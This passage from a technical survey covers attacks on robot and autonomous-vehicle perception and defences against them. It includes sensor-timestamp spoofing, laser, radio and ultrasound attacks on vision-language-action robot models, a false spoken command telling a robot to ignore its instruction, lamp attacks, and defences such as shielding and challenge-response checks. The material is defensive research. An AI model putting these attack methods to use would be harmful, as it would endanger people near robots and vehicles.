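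A tracker discards its errors within seconds, but some newer robots keep written summaries of past tasks and consult them later. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey of embodied agents that a false entry in such a memory could influence many later tasks, particularly if the robot condenses it into a general lesson. Only 2 of the 58 attack records they collected concern such memory or other stored context, so there is little evidence about how often this would happen.

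### Genuine data with the wrong time

Cameras and LiDARs take measurements at different rates, so a robot that combines them has to decide which measurements belong together. It usually relies on timestamps. For a camera picture with timestamp *t*_C, the software looks for the LiDAR scan whose timestamp *t*_L is closest and accepts the pair if

|*t*_C − *t*_L| ≤ τ,

where τ is a set tolerance, such as 100 milliseconds. It doesn't check whether the picture and the scan show the same moment.

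Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, exploit this in an attack they call DejaVu. Suppose a LiDAR records a scan at 900 milliseconds and an attacker changes its timestamp to 1,000. The software pairs it with a picture that the camera took at 1,000 milliseconds. The reported gap is zero, but the true gap is 100 milliseconds. The position error is the relative speed multiplied by the true gap:

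20 m/s × 0.1 s = 2 m.

If two cars approach each other, each at 20 metres per second, the error doubles to 4 metres. If a robot arm's hand moves at half a metre per second, the error is 5 centimetres, enough to miss a handle.

Here the camera picture and the LiDAR scan are each complete and correct, whereas *GlitchHiker* combined parts of frames from different moments and left a visible seam.

The researchers delayed the data by whole frames and measured how two detection models and one tracking model performed. The losses in the table are relative, so the 88.5% loss means the score for cars fell from 84.1 to 9.7.

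| Model and data | Task | Delay | Loss in score for cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, KITTI | Detection | LiDAR, 1 frame | 88.5% |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | Detection | LiDAR, 1 frame | 65.6% |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | Detection | Camera, 1 frame | 7.4% |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | Detection | Both, 1 frame | 89.2% |
| MMF-JDT, KITTI | Tracking | Camera, 3 frames | 73% |
| MMF-JDT, KITTI | Tracking | Both, constant 5 frames | 1.4% |
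| MMF-JDT, KITTI | Tracking | Both, random, up to 5 frames | 60.5% |

A detection score can fall even when the model still detects the cars. The score compares each predicted box with the car's current position, and a model that relies on an old scan often draws the box where the car used to be. KITTI's standard test for cars requires the predicted and true boxes to overlap by 70% of the space they cover together. For a car 4 metres long, a shift of about 0.7 metres along its length fails the test. Some cars in the DejaVu tests did go undetected, but many of those counted as missed may have had boxes roughly 2 metres out of place. Such errors are still dangerous, though a vehicle might brake anyway.

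The results also suggest that old data can do as much harm as mismatched data. Delaying both of BEVFusion's sensors by one frame kept the camera image and LiDAR scan in step but caused a larger loss than delaying the LiDAR alone. MVXNet lost about as much when both sensors were late as when only the LiDAR was. A check that compares the camera with the LiDAR would miss an equal delay in both.

By contrast, an equal delay of five frames barely lowered the tracking score, which counts missed objects, false objects and identity mix-ups. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that tracking depends less on precise three-dimensional boxes and more on camera detail to recognise the same car again. Random delays did more harm because they disturbed the order of events.

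Delays counted in frames are hard to compare between datasets. One frame in KITTI is about 100 milliseconds. The nuScenes LiDAR scans 20 times a second, but the dataset has annotations only twice a second. If a nuScenes frame means an annotated one, a one-frame delay lasts half a second, during which a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres.

### What DejaVu needs, and how to protect timestamps

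A DejaVu attacker, unlike one using a laser or a loudspeaker, needs access to the vehicle's network or a device on it. That access could come from a maintenance port, a flaw in an internet-connected component or a part tampered with before installation. Shahriar and colleagues describe three ways to use it to falsify the time. The attacker can disrupt the protocol that synchronizes the devices' clocks, take control of a sensor's computer and change its timestamps, or pose as a sensor and send old data with new timestamps.

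They tested the first method on a network of four computers, two of which replayed recorded camera and LiDAR data. A malicious computer took over as the reference clock, and the software began to accept pairs whose true time gap exceeded its 100-millisecond limit. They tested the third method in a simulated city with Autoware. In one scene, the car failed to register an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. These tests didn't measure how often false timing would cause such errors. The researchers haven't tested the attack on a real vehicle, where irregular network delays could make the timing harder to control.

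The researchers first propose protecting the timestamps. Each sensor would take the time from a hardware clock, number its messages in order and add a cryptographic signature. This would stop an outsider from changing a timestamp or posing as the LiDAR. But an attacker who controls the sensor's computer could sign a false time, and if the shared clock were wrong, even validly signed messages would carry the wrong time. The researchers also propose comparing several time sources, such as the network clock, satellite time and each device's own clock.

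A second defence is to check the data for signs of bad timing. Shahriar and colleagues built a detector that measures how well recent pictures and scans match, using three consecutive messages from each sensor, and trained it only on normal data. For constant delays, it achieved an AUC of 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes, where 1 is perfect. For random delays, the figures were 0.92 and 0.88, because some random shifts left the sensors nearly synchronised. Even a 1% false alarm rate would be a nuisance, since a robot that combines data ten times a second would get a false alarm about every ten seconds.

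When the timing looks doubtful, the software could give the late sensor less weight or correct for the delay. The researchers also suggest slowing down and keeping a larger distance from other vehicles. Slowing down reduces the position error, which depends on speed. At 5 metres per second, a 100-millisecond delay misplaces a stationary object by half a metre, compared with 2 metres at 20 metres per second. An oncoming car's own speed still adds to the error.

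## What do sensor attacks do to robots run by vision-language-action models?

A VLA model outputs movement commands directly, whereas the detectors in the earlier experiments output boxes and labels that other software could check before a vehicle moved.

### From a picture to a movement

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe three parts that modern VLA models share. A visual encoder divides each camera picture into small patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. A language backbone, a network first trained on large amounts of text, combines those numbers with the instruction and often with joint readings, the robot's own measurements of where its arm and gripper are. An action decoder turns the result into commands. In symbols, the model draws an action *a* from a probability distribution

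π(*a* | *v*, *s*, *l*),

where *v* stands for the pictures, *s* for the joint readings and *l* for the instruction. The action is typically a small movement and rotation of the hand, plus a command to open or close the gripper.

Most VLA models learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and the model learns to predict their actions from the camera images. If none of those images is corrupted, the model doesn't learn from them to stop when it receives a corrupted one, so it will still output a command.

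Without a list of objects from the model, other software can't reject a detected cup position that jumps half a metre between frames. The motor controller can block a command that exceeds the arm's limits, but a smooth reach towards the wrong place stays within those limits. Engineers would have to add any check on the camera images outside the model.

One false picture can also affect several movements, because many models predict a "chunk" of future actions at once. SmolVLA and π₀.₅, which appear later in this section, predict 50 actions at a time. A robot that carries out 30 actions a second takes about 1.7 seconds to finish a chunk of that size. If its hand moves at 10 centimetres a second and the robot finishes the chunk before using a new picture, the hand travels about 17 centimetres based on the false one. Using only the first part of each chunk shortens that distance.

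### Eight attacks on four models

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what they describe as the first systematic set of physical sensor attacks on VLA models in *Phantom Menace*. The attacker can send signals at the robot's sensors but knows nothing about the model's internals. Six attacks target cameras: blinding them with a laser, projecting a false image, adding coloured laser stripes, creating false-coloured strips with radio interference, cutting and rejoining frames with radio interference, and blurring the picture with ultrasound. Two more target the microphone that receives spoken instructions, either by drowning out the instruction with inaudible noise or by adding a false command.

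The researchers first imitated the attacks in software. They recorded real laser and projector patterns and laid them over simulated camera images. They reproduced the other camera effects from the papers that discovered them. They ran four models on the four groups of LIBERO tasks, with each camera attack at three strengths. For the microphone attacks, they replaced the instruction with the word "None" or added a command to ignore it and not move.

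They then attacked a real Franka Panda, a robot arm common in research labs, which had one camera facing the table and another on its wrist. They trained each model further on an hour of demonstrations of picking up and placing a block and ran ten trials per case.

Each table cell gives the simulated success rate at the strongest setting, averaged over the four task groups, followed by the number of successes in ten real trials.

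| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ | π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%, 5 | 97%, 8 | 94%, 10 | 86%, 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%, 0 | 48%, 0 | 53%, 0 | 61%, 0 |
| Light projection | 39%, 0 | 93%, 1 | 91%, 1 | 84%, 0 |
| Radio, coloured strips | 46%, 0 | 96%, 0 | 93%, 6 | 84%, 0 |
| Radio, cut frames | 2%, 0 | 66%, 0 | 76%, 0 | 76%, 0 |
| Laser stripes | 6%, 0 | 83%, 0 | 76%, 3 | 78%, 0 |
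| Ultrasound blur | 0%, 0 | 45%, 0 | 61%, 1 | 68%, 0 |
| Voice blocked | 0%, 0 | 62%, 7 | 18%, 0 | 38%, 3 |
| False voice command | 47%, 3 | 2%, 0 | 78%, 9 | 86%, 9 |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Under strong laser blinding, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 87.8% of the tasks that vary the objects' positions, but in only 5.6% of those that vary which object to handle. The attacks generally disrupted long tasks most, probably because a long task gives the robot more chances to make an error it can't undo.

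How much a model needs its instruction also depends on the task. In one group of tasks, the scene stays the same and only the goal changes, so a robot without an instruction can't know what to do. With the spoken instruction blocked, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded at 10.2% of these tasks, and the other models succeeded at fewer. In the other groups, each scene has only one instruction, so the picture alone can reveal the task.

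OpenVLA-OFT followed the false command far more often than the other models. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a component that uses the instruction to adjust how the model processes the picture, which makes it follow instructions more closely. They didn't test the model without that component.

The real attacks made the gripper release objects, the arm hit things or pick up the wrong object, and the robot move erratically. The paper shows examples of each behavior but doesn't report how often each occurred, so its success rates don't distinguish a robot that stood still from one that caused damage.

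### Do simulation and reality agree?

Lu and colleagues conclude that the physical results show "strong alignment" with the simulated ones. That is reasonable for the microphone attacks, because the four models ranked in nearly the same order in simulation as in the real trials. In both, a false command stopped OpenVLA-OFT but barely affected the two π₀ models.

Simulations and real-robot tests agree that camera attacks reduce success, but not on how much. Across 18 pairings of a model (OpenVLA-OFT, π₀ or π₀-FAST) with a camera attack, average success in simulation ranged from 45% to 96%, yet in 13 of the 18 the real robot never succeeded. Under strong light projection, π₀ succeeded in 77% to 97.8% of simulated tasks, depending on the task group, but in only 1 of 10 real trials. Chance can't explain that gap, because if the true success rate were 77%, ten trials would produce one success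 or none only about once in 70,000 experiments.

Simulation also failed to predict which model would withstand the attacks best. In simulation, π₀-FAST did as well as π₀ or better against laser blinding, cut frames, laser stripes and blur. On the real arm, π₀-FAST failed in all 60 trials with camera attacks, while π₀ succeeded in 11.

For laser blinding, the software used to imitate the attack suggests one reason. It computes each pixel as

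attacked = (1 − α) · original + α · laser pattern,

with α = 0.9 at the strongest setting. Take two neighbouring pixels with values of 200 and 100. After blending, they keep 20 and 10 of their original light and gain about the same amount from the laser, so they still differ by 10 levels. A faint copy of the scene survives everywhere. In a picture that a real laser has saturated, both pixels read 255 and the difference is gone. A weighted average of two valid pixel values can never exceed the maximum, so this simulated blinding cannot saturate a pixel in the way that gives the real attack its force.

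Other differences may also matter. The real task was not one of the simulated ones, and the models had learned it from a single hour of data. The paper doesn't say which of the two cameras each attack reached, or from how far away. The ultrasound result is hard to interpret because the blur attack needs a camera that uses a motion sensor to steady its picture, and the paper doesn't explain how the cameras on the real arm steadied theirs.

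Ten trials also leave the real success rates uncertain. If a robot's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 26%. A result of 0 out of 10 is therefore compatible with a robot that succeeds a quarter of the time. OpenVLA's drop from 5 successes to 3 under the false voice command could easily be chance. After 100 failures in a row, the same calculation would put that limit at about 3%. Tests on this scale are possible with real robots. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 100 real trials for each condition of a printed-patch attack that cut average success from 72% to 23%.

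### What extra cameras and joint readings contribute

OpenVLA did much worse in simulation than the other three models. Lu and colleagues attribute the greater robustness of OpenVLA-OFT and the π₀ models to their use of several cameras and, for OpenVLA-OFT, also to its use of joint readings. But the four models also differ in their training and in how they produce actions, and the study didn't remove a camera or the joint readings from any of them. On the real arm, the advantage over OpenVLA mostly disappeared.

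Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, ran the missing comparison on two newer models, π₀.₅ and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. They trained versions of each with and without joint readings, then made one of two cameras either turn black or keep repeating its last picture. These were simulated faults rather than attacks, but a black picture removes the scene much as saturation does, and a frozen one resembles the old data that a DejaVu attacker replays. The table shows π₀.₅ on one group of LIBERO tasks, with 150 attempts per condition and the fault present from the start. The last column counts attempts in which the robot pressed on something with more than 100 newtons for at least a quarter of a second.

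| Camera fault | Success with joint readings | Success without | Hard contact, with joint readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 94.7% | 0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 1.3% | 36.7% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 0.7% | 36.0% |

The second camera worked perfectly but did not compensate for the first. Joint readings helped when a camera went black but made almost no difference to success when it froze. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, π₀.₅ dropped the object in 4.0% of attempts with joint readings and 28.7% without them.

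A frozen picture did more physical harm than a black one, probably because it looks normal. For the first second after the wrist camera froze, both models' commands pointed in almost the same direction as usual. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, the commands had no consistent relation to the correct direction, while the robot was still acting on an old image of a scene that had changed.

On a real WidowX, a small research arm, π₀.₅ with joint readings succeeded in all ten trials when there was no fault, in nine when the scene camera's image was black and in five when it was frozen. It never succeeded when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. The wrist camera matters so much because it provides the close view of the object and the gripper's fingers. In simulation, when Suh and colleagues erased only the objects from the wrist camera's image, success fell below 3%, even though the scene camera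 still showed them.

Extra cameras also give an attacker more places to interfere. In tests with a patterned object, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* found that task success fell by 14 to 19% when one camera could see the object and by 31 to 40% when three could. The object lowered task success more through the wrist cameras than through the one above the table.

Joint readings seem to matter little while the cameras work. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) added errors of up to 5 centimetres to the hand position that VLA models receive, and the average success rate of eight models stayed at 93%. The models apparently inferred the arm's position from the camera images. The motor controller doesn't receive those images, and a 2-centimetre error in its own estimate cut the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT from 96% to 47%. An attacker who corrupts a joint sensor could therefore do far more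 harm through the controller than through the VLA model. Neither study combined a failed camera with false joint readings, although a model that uses those readings as a backup might be most vulnerable in that case.

### Training on attacked pictures

Lu and colleagues also tried adversarial training. They trained the models further on data, 30% of which contained one of the six simulated camera attacks, with the type and strength chosen at random. The table gives success rates in simulation under medium-strength attacks, averaged over the four groups of tasks.

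| Attack | OpenVLA before | OpenVLA after | OpenVLA-OFT before | OpenVLA-OFT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser blinding | 53% | 70% | 95% | 97% |
| Light projection | 42% | 45% | 96% | 96% |
| Radio, coloured strips | 43% | 62% | 96% | 96% |
| Radio, cut frames | 4% | 16% | 75% | 93% |
| Laser stripes | 24% | 68% | 90% | 96% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0% | 44% | 68% | 97% |

OpenVLA improved most against blur, with its success rate rising from almost zero to between 8.0% and 66.6%, depending on the group of tasks. The training reduced performance only slightly in normal conditions. The paper reports a loss of about 3%, which matches the result for OpenVLA, but the average loss across all four models was about 1.4 percentage points.

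With cut frames, OpenVLA still failed every long task, probably because this attack changes where objects appear in the picture. At medium strength, the software removes a band one-fifth of the picture's height, shifts everything below it up to close the gap and repeats the bottom of the picture to fill the space left there. If the picture covers a metre of table from top to bottom, a cup below the cut appears about 20 centimetres from its true position. Stripes and blur degrade the cup's appearance but leave it roughly in place.

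The defence was tested only against the six attacks used to train it. The paper calls these attacks "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike anything in the training data, but adversarial training added them to that data. A fair test of general robustness would involve training on five attacks and testing on the sixth. The published results also omit the strongest settings and the real robot arm. Since real camera attacks did much more damage than their simulated versions, success against the simulated ones is weak evidence of protection.

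Two other results suggest that training on altered or varied pictures helps against an unfamiliar attack mainly when the attack causes a related picture fault. Suh and colleagues trained π₀.₅ with one camera black in 20% of the examples, then tested it with that camera frozen. The training raised success from 2.7% to 53.0% for the scene camera and from 0% to 30.0% for the wrist camera, so some of the benefit carried over. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version trained on varied pictures. The extra training helped when they moved or turned the scene camera, but made no real difference to faults that leave the picture unchanged, such as an arm that moves at the wrong speed or in a slightly wrong direction.

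A higher success rate can also hide new risks. In a version of π₀.₅ without joint readings, training with black images from the wrist camera made the arm exceed its speed limits less often when that camera froze. But it raised the share of time the robot touched things it should have avoided from 5.9% to 10.0%.

### A defence that removed colour

An ordinary coloured lamp can be enough to make a VLA model fail. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, built a method called FLARE that searches for the most harmful setting of a spotlight above a simulated table. The lamp shines on the scene and doesn't change during the task. For each setting, FLARE runs the robot and computes

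score = average distance from the normal path + λ₁ · final distance + λ₂ · failure,

where "failure" is 1 if the task failed and 0 otherwise, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. It tries 300 settings, using earlier scores to choose the next one, and needs no access to the model's internals.

On three groups of LIBERO tasks, the most damaging lamp setting found by the search reduced the success rate of SmolVLA, a small open model, from 81.2%, 89.4% and 58.4% to zero. The arm strayed as far as 115.5 centimetres from its normal path. OpenVLA's success rate fell to between 1.6% and 11.2%. But random lamp settings alone cut SmolVLA's success rate to between 7.8% and 22.4%, so the search added comparatively little. The simulated training pictures had no shadows or reflections, but the researchers switched both on for every test. They describe the result mainly as a failure to cope with unfamiliar conditions,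 and the large drop under random lighting supports that interpretation.

A common defence is to vary the colours of the training pictures at random. In simulation, the optimised lamp barely affected the success rate of a model trained this way. The model had learned to work without colour. Its success rate hardly changed when it was given grey pictures, reaching 90.5% on one group of tasks, while the undefended model's fell to 10% or less.

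This happens because of how the training varies colour. Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, measured as an angle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. If a demonstration shows a robot picking up a red ball beside a blue one, and the training software rotates all hues by 120°, the red ball becomes green and the blue one becomes red. The instruction still says "red", but the arm in the recording reaches for the ball that is now green. After thousands of such examples with random angles, colour no longer predicts which object the arm will reach for, so the model relies on shape and position.

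Standard benchmarks rarely reveal the loss because few of their tasks depend on colour alone. Lu and colleagues used the same kind of task to check their own training for side effects, so they could have missed a similar loss.

ChromaGuard, the remedy by Watanabe and colleagues, varies saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness over the same ranges but leaves hue unchanged. They call this adversarial training, though they choose the changes at random instead of searching for the worst case. They tested it using a real spotlight and a small robot arm with two cameras, running 40 trials of a task with one ball and 80 of a task in which the robot had to choose between a red and a blue ball.

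| Model and training | One ball, normal light | One ball, attack | Choose by colour, normal light | Choose by colour, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, no defence | 67.5% | 0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| SmolVLA, all colours varied | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| π₀.₅, no defence | 77.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% | 18.8% |
| π₀.₅, all colours varied | 77.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
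| π₀.₅, ChromaGuard | 80.0% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 55.0% |

For SmolVLA, the improvement is much larger than the colour task's uncertainty of about 10 percentage points. The 48.8% for the colour-varied version (39 successes in 80 trials) is what guessing would produce. In about 37 of the 41 failures the robot took the wrong ball, so when it chose a ball, it was right about half the time.

ChromaGuard's success under attack in the colour task also fell, to 45.0%, when the other properties varied over narrower ranges. Telling red from pink, which have similar hues, was harder, with success rates of 82.5% in normal light and 72.5% under attack. The researchers didn't test a lamp that changes during the task or responds to what the robot does.

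The newer model, π₀.₅, resisted the lamp somewhat better than SmolVLA in the one-ball task, but without a defence it still lost two-thirds of its successes. In the colour task, it performed close to chance even in normal light, mostly failing by taking the wrong ball. ChromaGuard kept the lamp from making this worse but didn't enable the model to distinguish the balls, so the 55.0% result under attack isn't evidence that ChromaGuard preserved colour vision. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that the model's original training caused its difficulty with colour, but they didn't test this.

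## How can sensors be built to resist or reveal injected signals?

Some changes to a sensor weaken an injected signal before it becomes a measurement. Others vary how the sensor operates in a way the attacker can't predict, so that a false signal stands out. Adversarial training acts later, by helping a model cope with a damaged picture, but it can't recover detail that a saturated pixel never recorded.

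### Blocking and weakening the signal

An optical filter passes the wavelengths a sensor needs and blocks the rest. A filter that blocks infrared protects a colour camera from invisible light shone on a road sign, but it reduces night vision and doesn't stop a visible laser. A LiDAR can use a much narrower filter because it needs only the wavelength of its own laser. A spoofing laser uses the same wavelength, so it passes through the filter too.

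A global shutter prevents the stripes that pulsed light can cause in an image. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic argue in *DPhil the Future* that it also rules out any fine-grained injection with light. A global shutter doesn't stop blinding or radio interference.

Another option is to keep the rolling shutter but expose the rows in a random order. A light pulse would reach just as many rows, but they would be scattered across the picture. If the 77 damaged rows in the earlier example were scattered at random among 1,080, about 86% of them would have an undamaged row on each side, and software could use those neighbours to fill the gap. The software would first have to find the damaged rows, because many thin stripes, if left unrepaired, can hide more objects than one thick band. Moving objects would also have ragged edges, because neighbouring rows could be exposed up to 16 milliseconds apart.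 The order would make no difference in the dark, when one pulse reaches nearly every row.

The usual protection against radio waves is a conductive shield. *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Zhang, 2022) reports that Foo Kune and colleagues used one to weaken the signal injected into a webcam by 40 decibels. For the same effect, an attacker would need 10,000 times as much power or, in open space, would have to move to a hundredth of the distance. Seams, ventilation holes and cable entries weaken a shield, and a camera needs an opening for its lens. Thicker material adds weight, which a drone can't easily carry. Shielding against magnetic fields requires a different material, which designers often reject as too heavy and expensive.

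Shorter circuit traces also make signals harder to inject. Zhang cites an analysis in which halving the traces' length meant the attacker needed four times the power. But smaller parts aren't safer in every respect, since most of the accelerometers that resisted sound in *WALNUT* were larger models.

Camera links often use differential wiring, in which the receiver subtracts the signal on one wire from the signal on another to cancel interference. In a thesis, Zhang showed that this protection can fail at high frequencies. The receiver's two inputs are never perfectly matched, so some interference remains after the subtraction. Circuits that protect the chip from static electricity can then turn this remainder into a steady voltage, which the receiver reads as a 0 or a 1. Zhang used these flaws to inject complete false messages into a CAN bus, a network that connects components in cars. The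 transmitter was close to the wires, and Zhang didn't establish how far away the attack would work.

A filter can remove frequencies that the sensor doesn't need to measure, but it has to come before the amplifier, because the amplifier can shift high-frequency interference into the signal's frequency band. The filter still passes interference that is already in that band. Zhang adds that unwanted electrical properties of the filter's components can let very high frequencies through again, so engineers have to test the finished circuit.

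If interference still gets in, it can be measured with a dummy sensor, a second circuit that picks up the same interference but doesn't respond to the quantity being measured. If a thermometer reads 38 °C and its dummy measures 13 degrees of interference, subtracting gives 25 °C. The two circuits are hard to match, and a dummy that picks up 10% less interference than the thermometer would leave an error of 1.3 degrees.

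Motion sensors need protection from vibration as well. Barriers around the sensor block only part of the sound, as Son and colleagues found. A soft mount can reduce vibration that arrives through the robot's frame. Well above the mount's own resonant frequency *f*ₘ, a lightly damped mount passes roughly

(*f*ₘ / *f*)²

of a vibration at frequency *f*. A mount that resonates at 100 hertz would pass about 1/2,500 of a 5,000-hertz vibration. It wouldn't stop sound that reaches the chip through the air, and it would amplify vibrations near 100 hertz, which a robot's own motors might produce. The sensor would also lag slightly behind the robot's fastest movements.

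### Sampling at irregular moments

Sound can make an accelerometer report steady motion because the sensor takes its samples at regular intervals. Random intervals break this pattern. A 5,000-hertz vibration completes a cycle every 200 microseconds. If the sensor delays each sample by a random time between 0 and 200 microseconds, the samples fall on all parts of the cycle equally often, and the false readings tend to cancel. The average of *n* samples then has a typical error of

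*A* / √(2*n*),

where *A* is the largest false reading the vibration can cause. With *A* equal to 1 g and 100 samples, the error is about 0.07 g, while regular sampling could produce a constant error of up to 1 g. A robot's real acceleration changes little in 200 microseconds, so the delays barely affect it.

Averaging 100 samples at 1,000 samples a second takes a tenth of a second, which may be too slow for a drone's flight controller. Random sampling also can't remove the steady offset from an overloaded amplifier, because that error arises before the sensor takes a sample. An attacker who knows about the random delays gains little unless they can predict each one.

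### Falling silent to expose an attacker

An active sensor sends out a signal and measures what comes back, so it can check for signals that it didn't cause. PyCRA, a method from 2015, switches the sensor's emitter off at random moments. The receiver should then detect nothing, so the sensor raises an alarm if energy still arrives. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) develops the method further.

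The check catches an attacker who transmits continuously. It can also catch one who watches the emitter and tries to stop when it does, because noticing the silence and stopping takes time. Let *r* be the attacker's total delay, including the time the signals spend travelling, and *w* the time between the emitter stopping and the first reading that ought to be zero. The check works if

*r* > *w*.

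The sensor can't make *w* zero, because its receiver needs time to settle after the real signal ends and the next sample may not come immediately. If the first usable reading comes 100 microseconds after the emitter stops, an attacker who stops within 10 microseconds goes undetected every time.

Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, used this weakness to bypass PyCRA completely. They demonstrated the bypass in theory and then on a medical device that counts drops of fluid, to which they had added PyCRA's check. The attack needed only cheap electronics. A sensor that samples faster gives an attacker less time to react, but the attacker can buy faster electronics too. Shin and colleagues concluded that no robust, general defence against the spoofing of active sensors existed at the time.

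PyCRA therefore remains useful against attackers who are slow or don't know about it. On a LiDAR that sends separate pulses, skipping a pulse would expose an attacker who sends false returns by predicting when the next pulse is due, but not one who replies only after detecting a pulse, because that attacker would stay silent too. The robot also loses a measurement each time the sensor goes silent.

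### Switching off the sensor itself

Many sensors, including microphones and thermometers, have no emitter to switch off. For these, Zhang and Rasmussen's *Detection of Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Sensor Systems* (2020) proposes switching off the sensor's power. The sensor should then output a known value, such as 0 volts. Radio interference in the wire between the sensor and the digitiser still produces a voltage, so the software can detect the interference.

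The sensor switches on and off in a secret pattern. Each secret bit controls one short cycle, in which the sensor is on for one half and off for the other. A 1 means off then on, and a 0 means on then off, so the secret 1100 produces

off–on, off–on, on–off, on–off.

If a room's temperature doesn't change during these four cycles, all four "on" readings should be equal and all four "off" readings should be zero. An attacker who wants to raise the temperature reading unnoticed has to raise every "on" reading by the same amount and leave every "off" reading alone. That requires guessing the order in each cycle. With *n* secret bits, the chance of guessing them all is

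1 / 2ⁿ,

which is 1 in 16 for four bits and 1 in 256 for eight. Zhang's thesis, which describes the method in detail, recommends a long secret such as 128 bits where the hardware allows it. A short one can still work, because an attacker who keeps guessing will usually set off many alarms before succeeding once.

Zhang tested the method on a microphone and a temperature sensor, with 100 measurements per condition. Without the defence, radio waves produced a false tone in the microphone that closely resembled a real one, and raised the temperature reading from 24.9 °C to 37.9 °C. With the defence, the system detected continuous interference in every measurement on both sensors and gave no false alarms. The antenna was 10 centimetres from the microphone and 1 centimetre from the temperature sensor.

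These attacks were not timed to avoid the "off" periods. To simulate an attacker who knew the defence, Zhang combined recordings made with and without interference, using coin tosses as the attacker's guesses. With a four-bit secret, the system caught 93 of 100 of these simulated attacks, close to the 93.75% predicted by the formula. This tested the detection rule without requiring a transmitter to switch on and off in step with a real sensor.

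The calculation also assumes that the attacker learns nothing about the secret while the sensor is using it. *GhostShot* and *GlitchHiker* worked out a camera's timing from its faint radio emissions. If the power switching produced similar emissions, an attacker might react to the pattern instead of guessing it, because the first half of a cycle would reveal whether the sensor will be on in the second half. If the sensor were measuring a constant temperature, changing only the second-half readings would make the "on" values unequal and raise an alarm. Sound changes constantly, so unequal readings are normal and the attack would be harder to detect.

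Even without such a leak, the guarantee is weaker for changing signals. An attacker who alters *k* readings escapes detection with a probability of 1/2ᵏ, so a single altered reading goes undetected half the time. A filter can remove an isolated spike, and an attacker who alters enough readings to have an effect is much more likely to be detected.

The defence also needs a faster digitiser, because the sensor measures its target only half the time. A microphone that records frequencies up to 20,000 hertz needs at least 80,000 samples a second. Zhang used about 667,000, partly because the software must discard readings taken while the voltage is rising or falling. A sensor that needs no power, such as a photodiode, requires an added switch within a few millimetres of its output, because interference that enters the wire before the switch would disappear whenever the switch opened, and the check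 would miss it.

Most importantly, the method detects only interference that enters after the transducer. A gyroscope shaken by sound or a microphone that receives a false voice command would also stop producing a signal when its power was off, so the method would miss both attacks. Zhang reports that later researchers adapted the approach to image sensors, but it can't identify a laser that produces charge in the pixels just as ordinary light does.

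### Recovering a scene from a jammed LiDAR

After a LiDAR detects jamming, the robot still needs to measure what is in front of it. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* describes how to recover the scene from data that most LiDARs discard.

After each pulse, the LiDAR's receiver records a waveform, which is the strength of the incoming light over time. The LiDAR normally picks the strongest peak, converts its delay into a distance and discards the rest. Suppose a car 30 metres away produces a reflection after 200 nanoseconds, but a stronger attack pulse arrives after 400. The LiDAR reports a point 60 metres away and the car is missing from the point cloud, but the waveform still has a smaller peak at 200 nanoseconds.

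Many LiDARs fire several lasers at once and record their reflections separately, which the researchers use to find that peak. An attacker's beam is usually wider than the LiDAR, so it puts the same pattern of pulses into every receiver. The real reflections differ because each laser hits a different part of the scene. If a second laser hits a wall 45 metres away, its waveform has the same attack pulse at 400 nanoseconds but a real reflection at 300 nanoseconds.

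The researchers first tried subtracting the average waveform from each one, but this left some attack pulses behind and weakened the real reflections. They then built PULSAR-Net, a neural network that labels each part of a waveform as background, real reflection or attack. Software deletes the pulses labeled as attacks and takes the strongest remaining peak.

They trained it on 1,000 driving scenes from the nuScenes dataset. They calculated the waveforms from ordinary point clouds and added simulated jamming. The table shows results on 100 other scenes. A point counts as recovered if it is within half a metre of its true position along the beam. The last column is a standard accuracy score for the object detector PointPillars, which scored 69.9 without an attack.

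| Lasers recorded together | Points correct, no defence | Points recovered by subtraction | Points recovered by PULSAR-Net | Detection score with PULSAR-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | Not applicable | 68% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3% | 38% | 83% | 60.0 |
| 5 | 3% | 38% | 86% | 63.3 |
| 25 | 3% | 37% | 86% | 64.0 |

With only one laser at a time, PULSAR-Net placed 68% of the points correctly, but the detector found almost nothing, apparently because the remaining false points ruined the shapes it relies on. Four lasers were enough to restore most of the detector's score, and more than five added little. Commercial LiDARs the paper lists record 8, 16 or 32 lasers at once.

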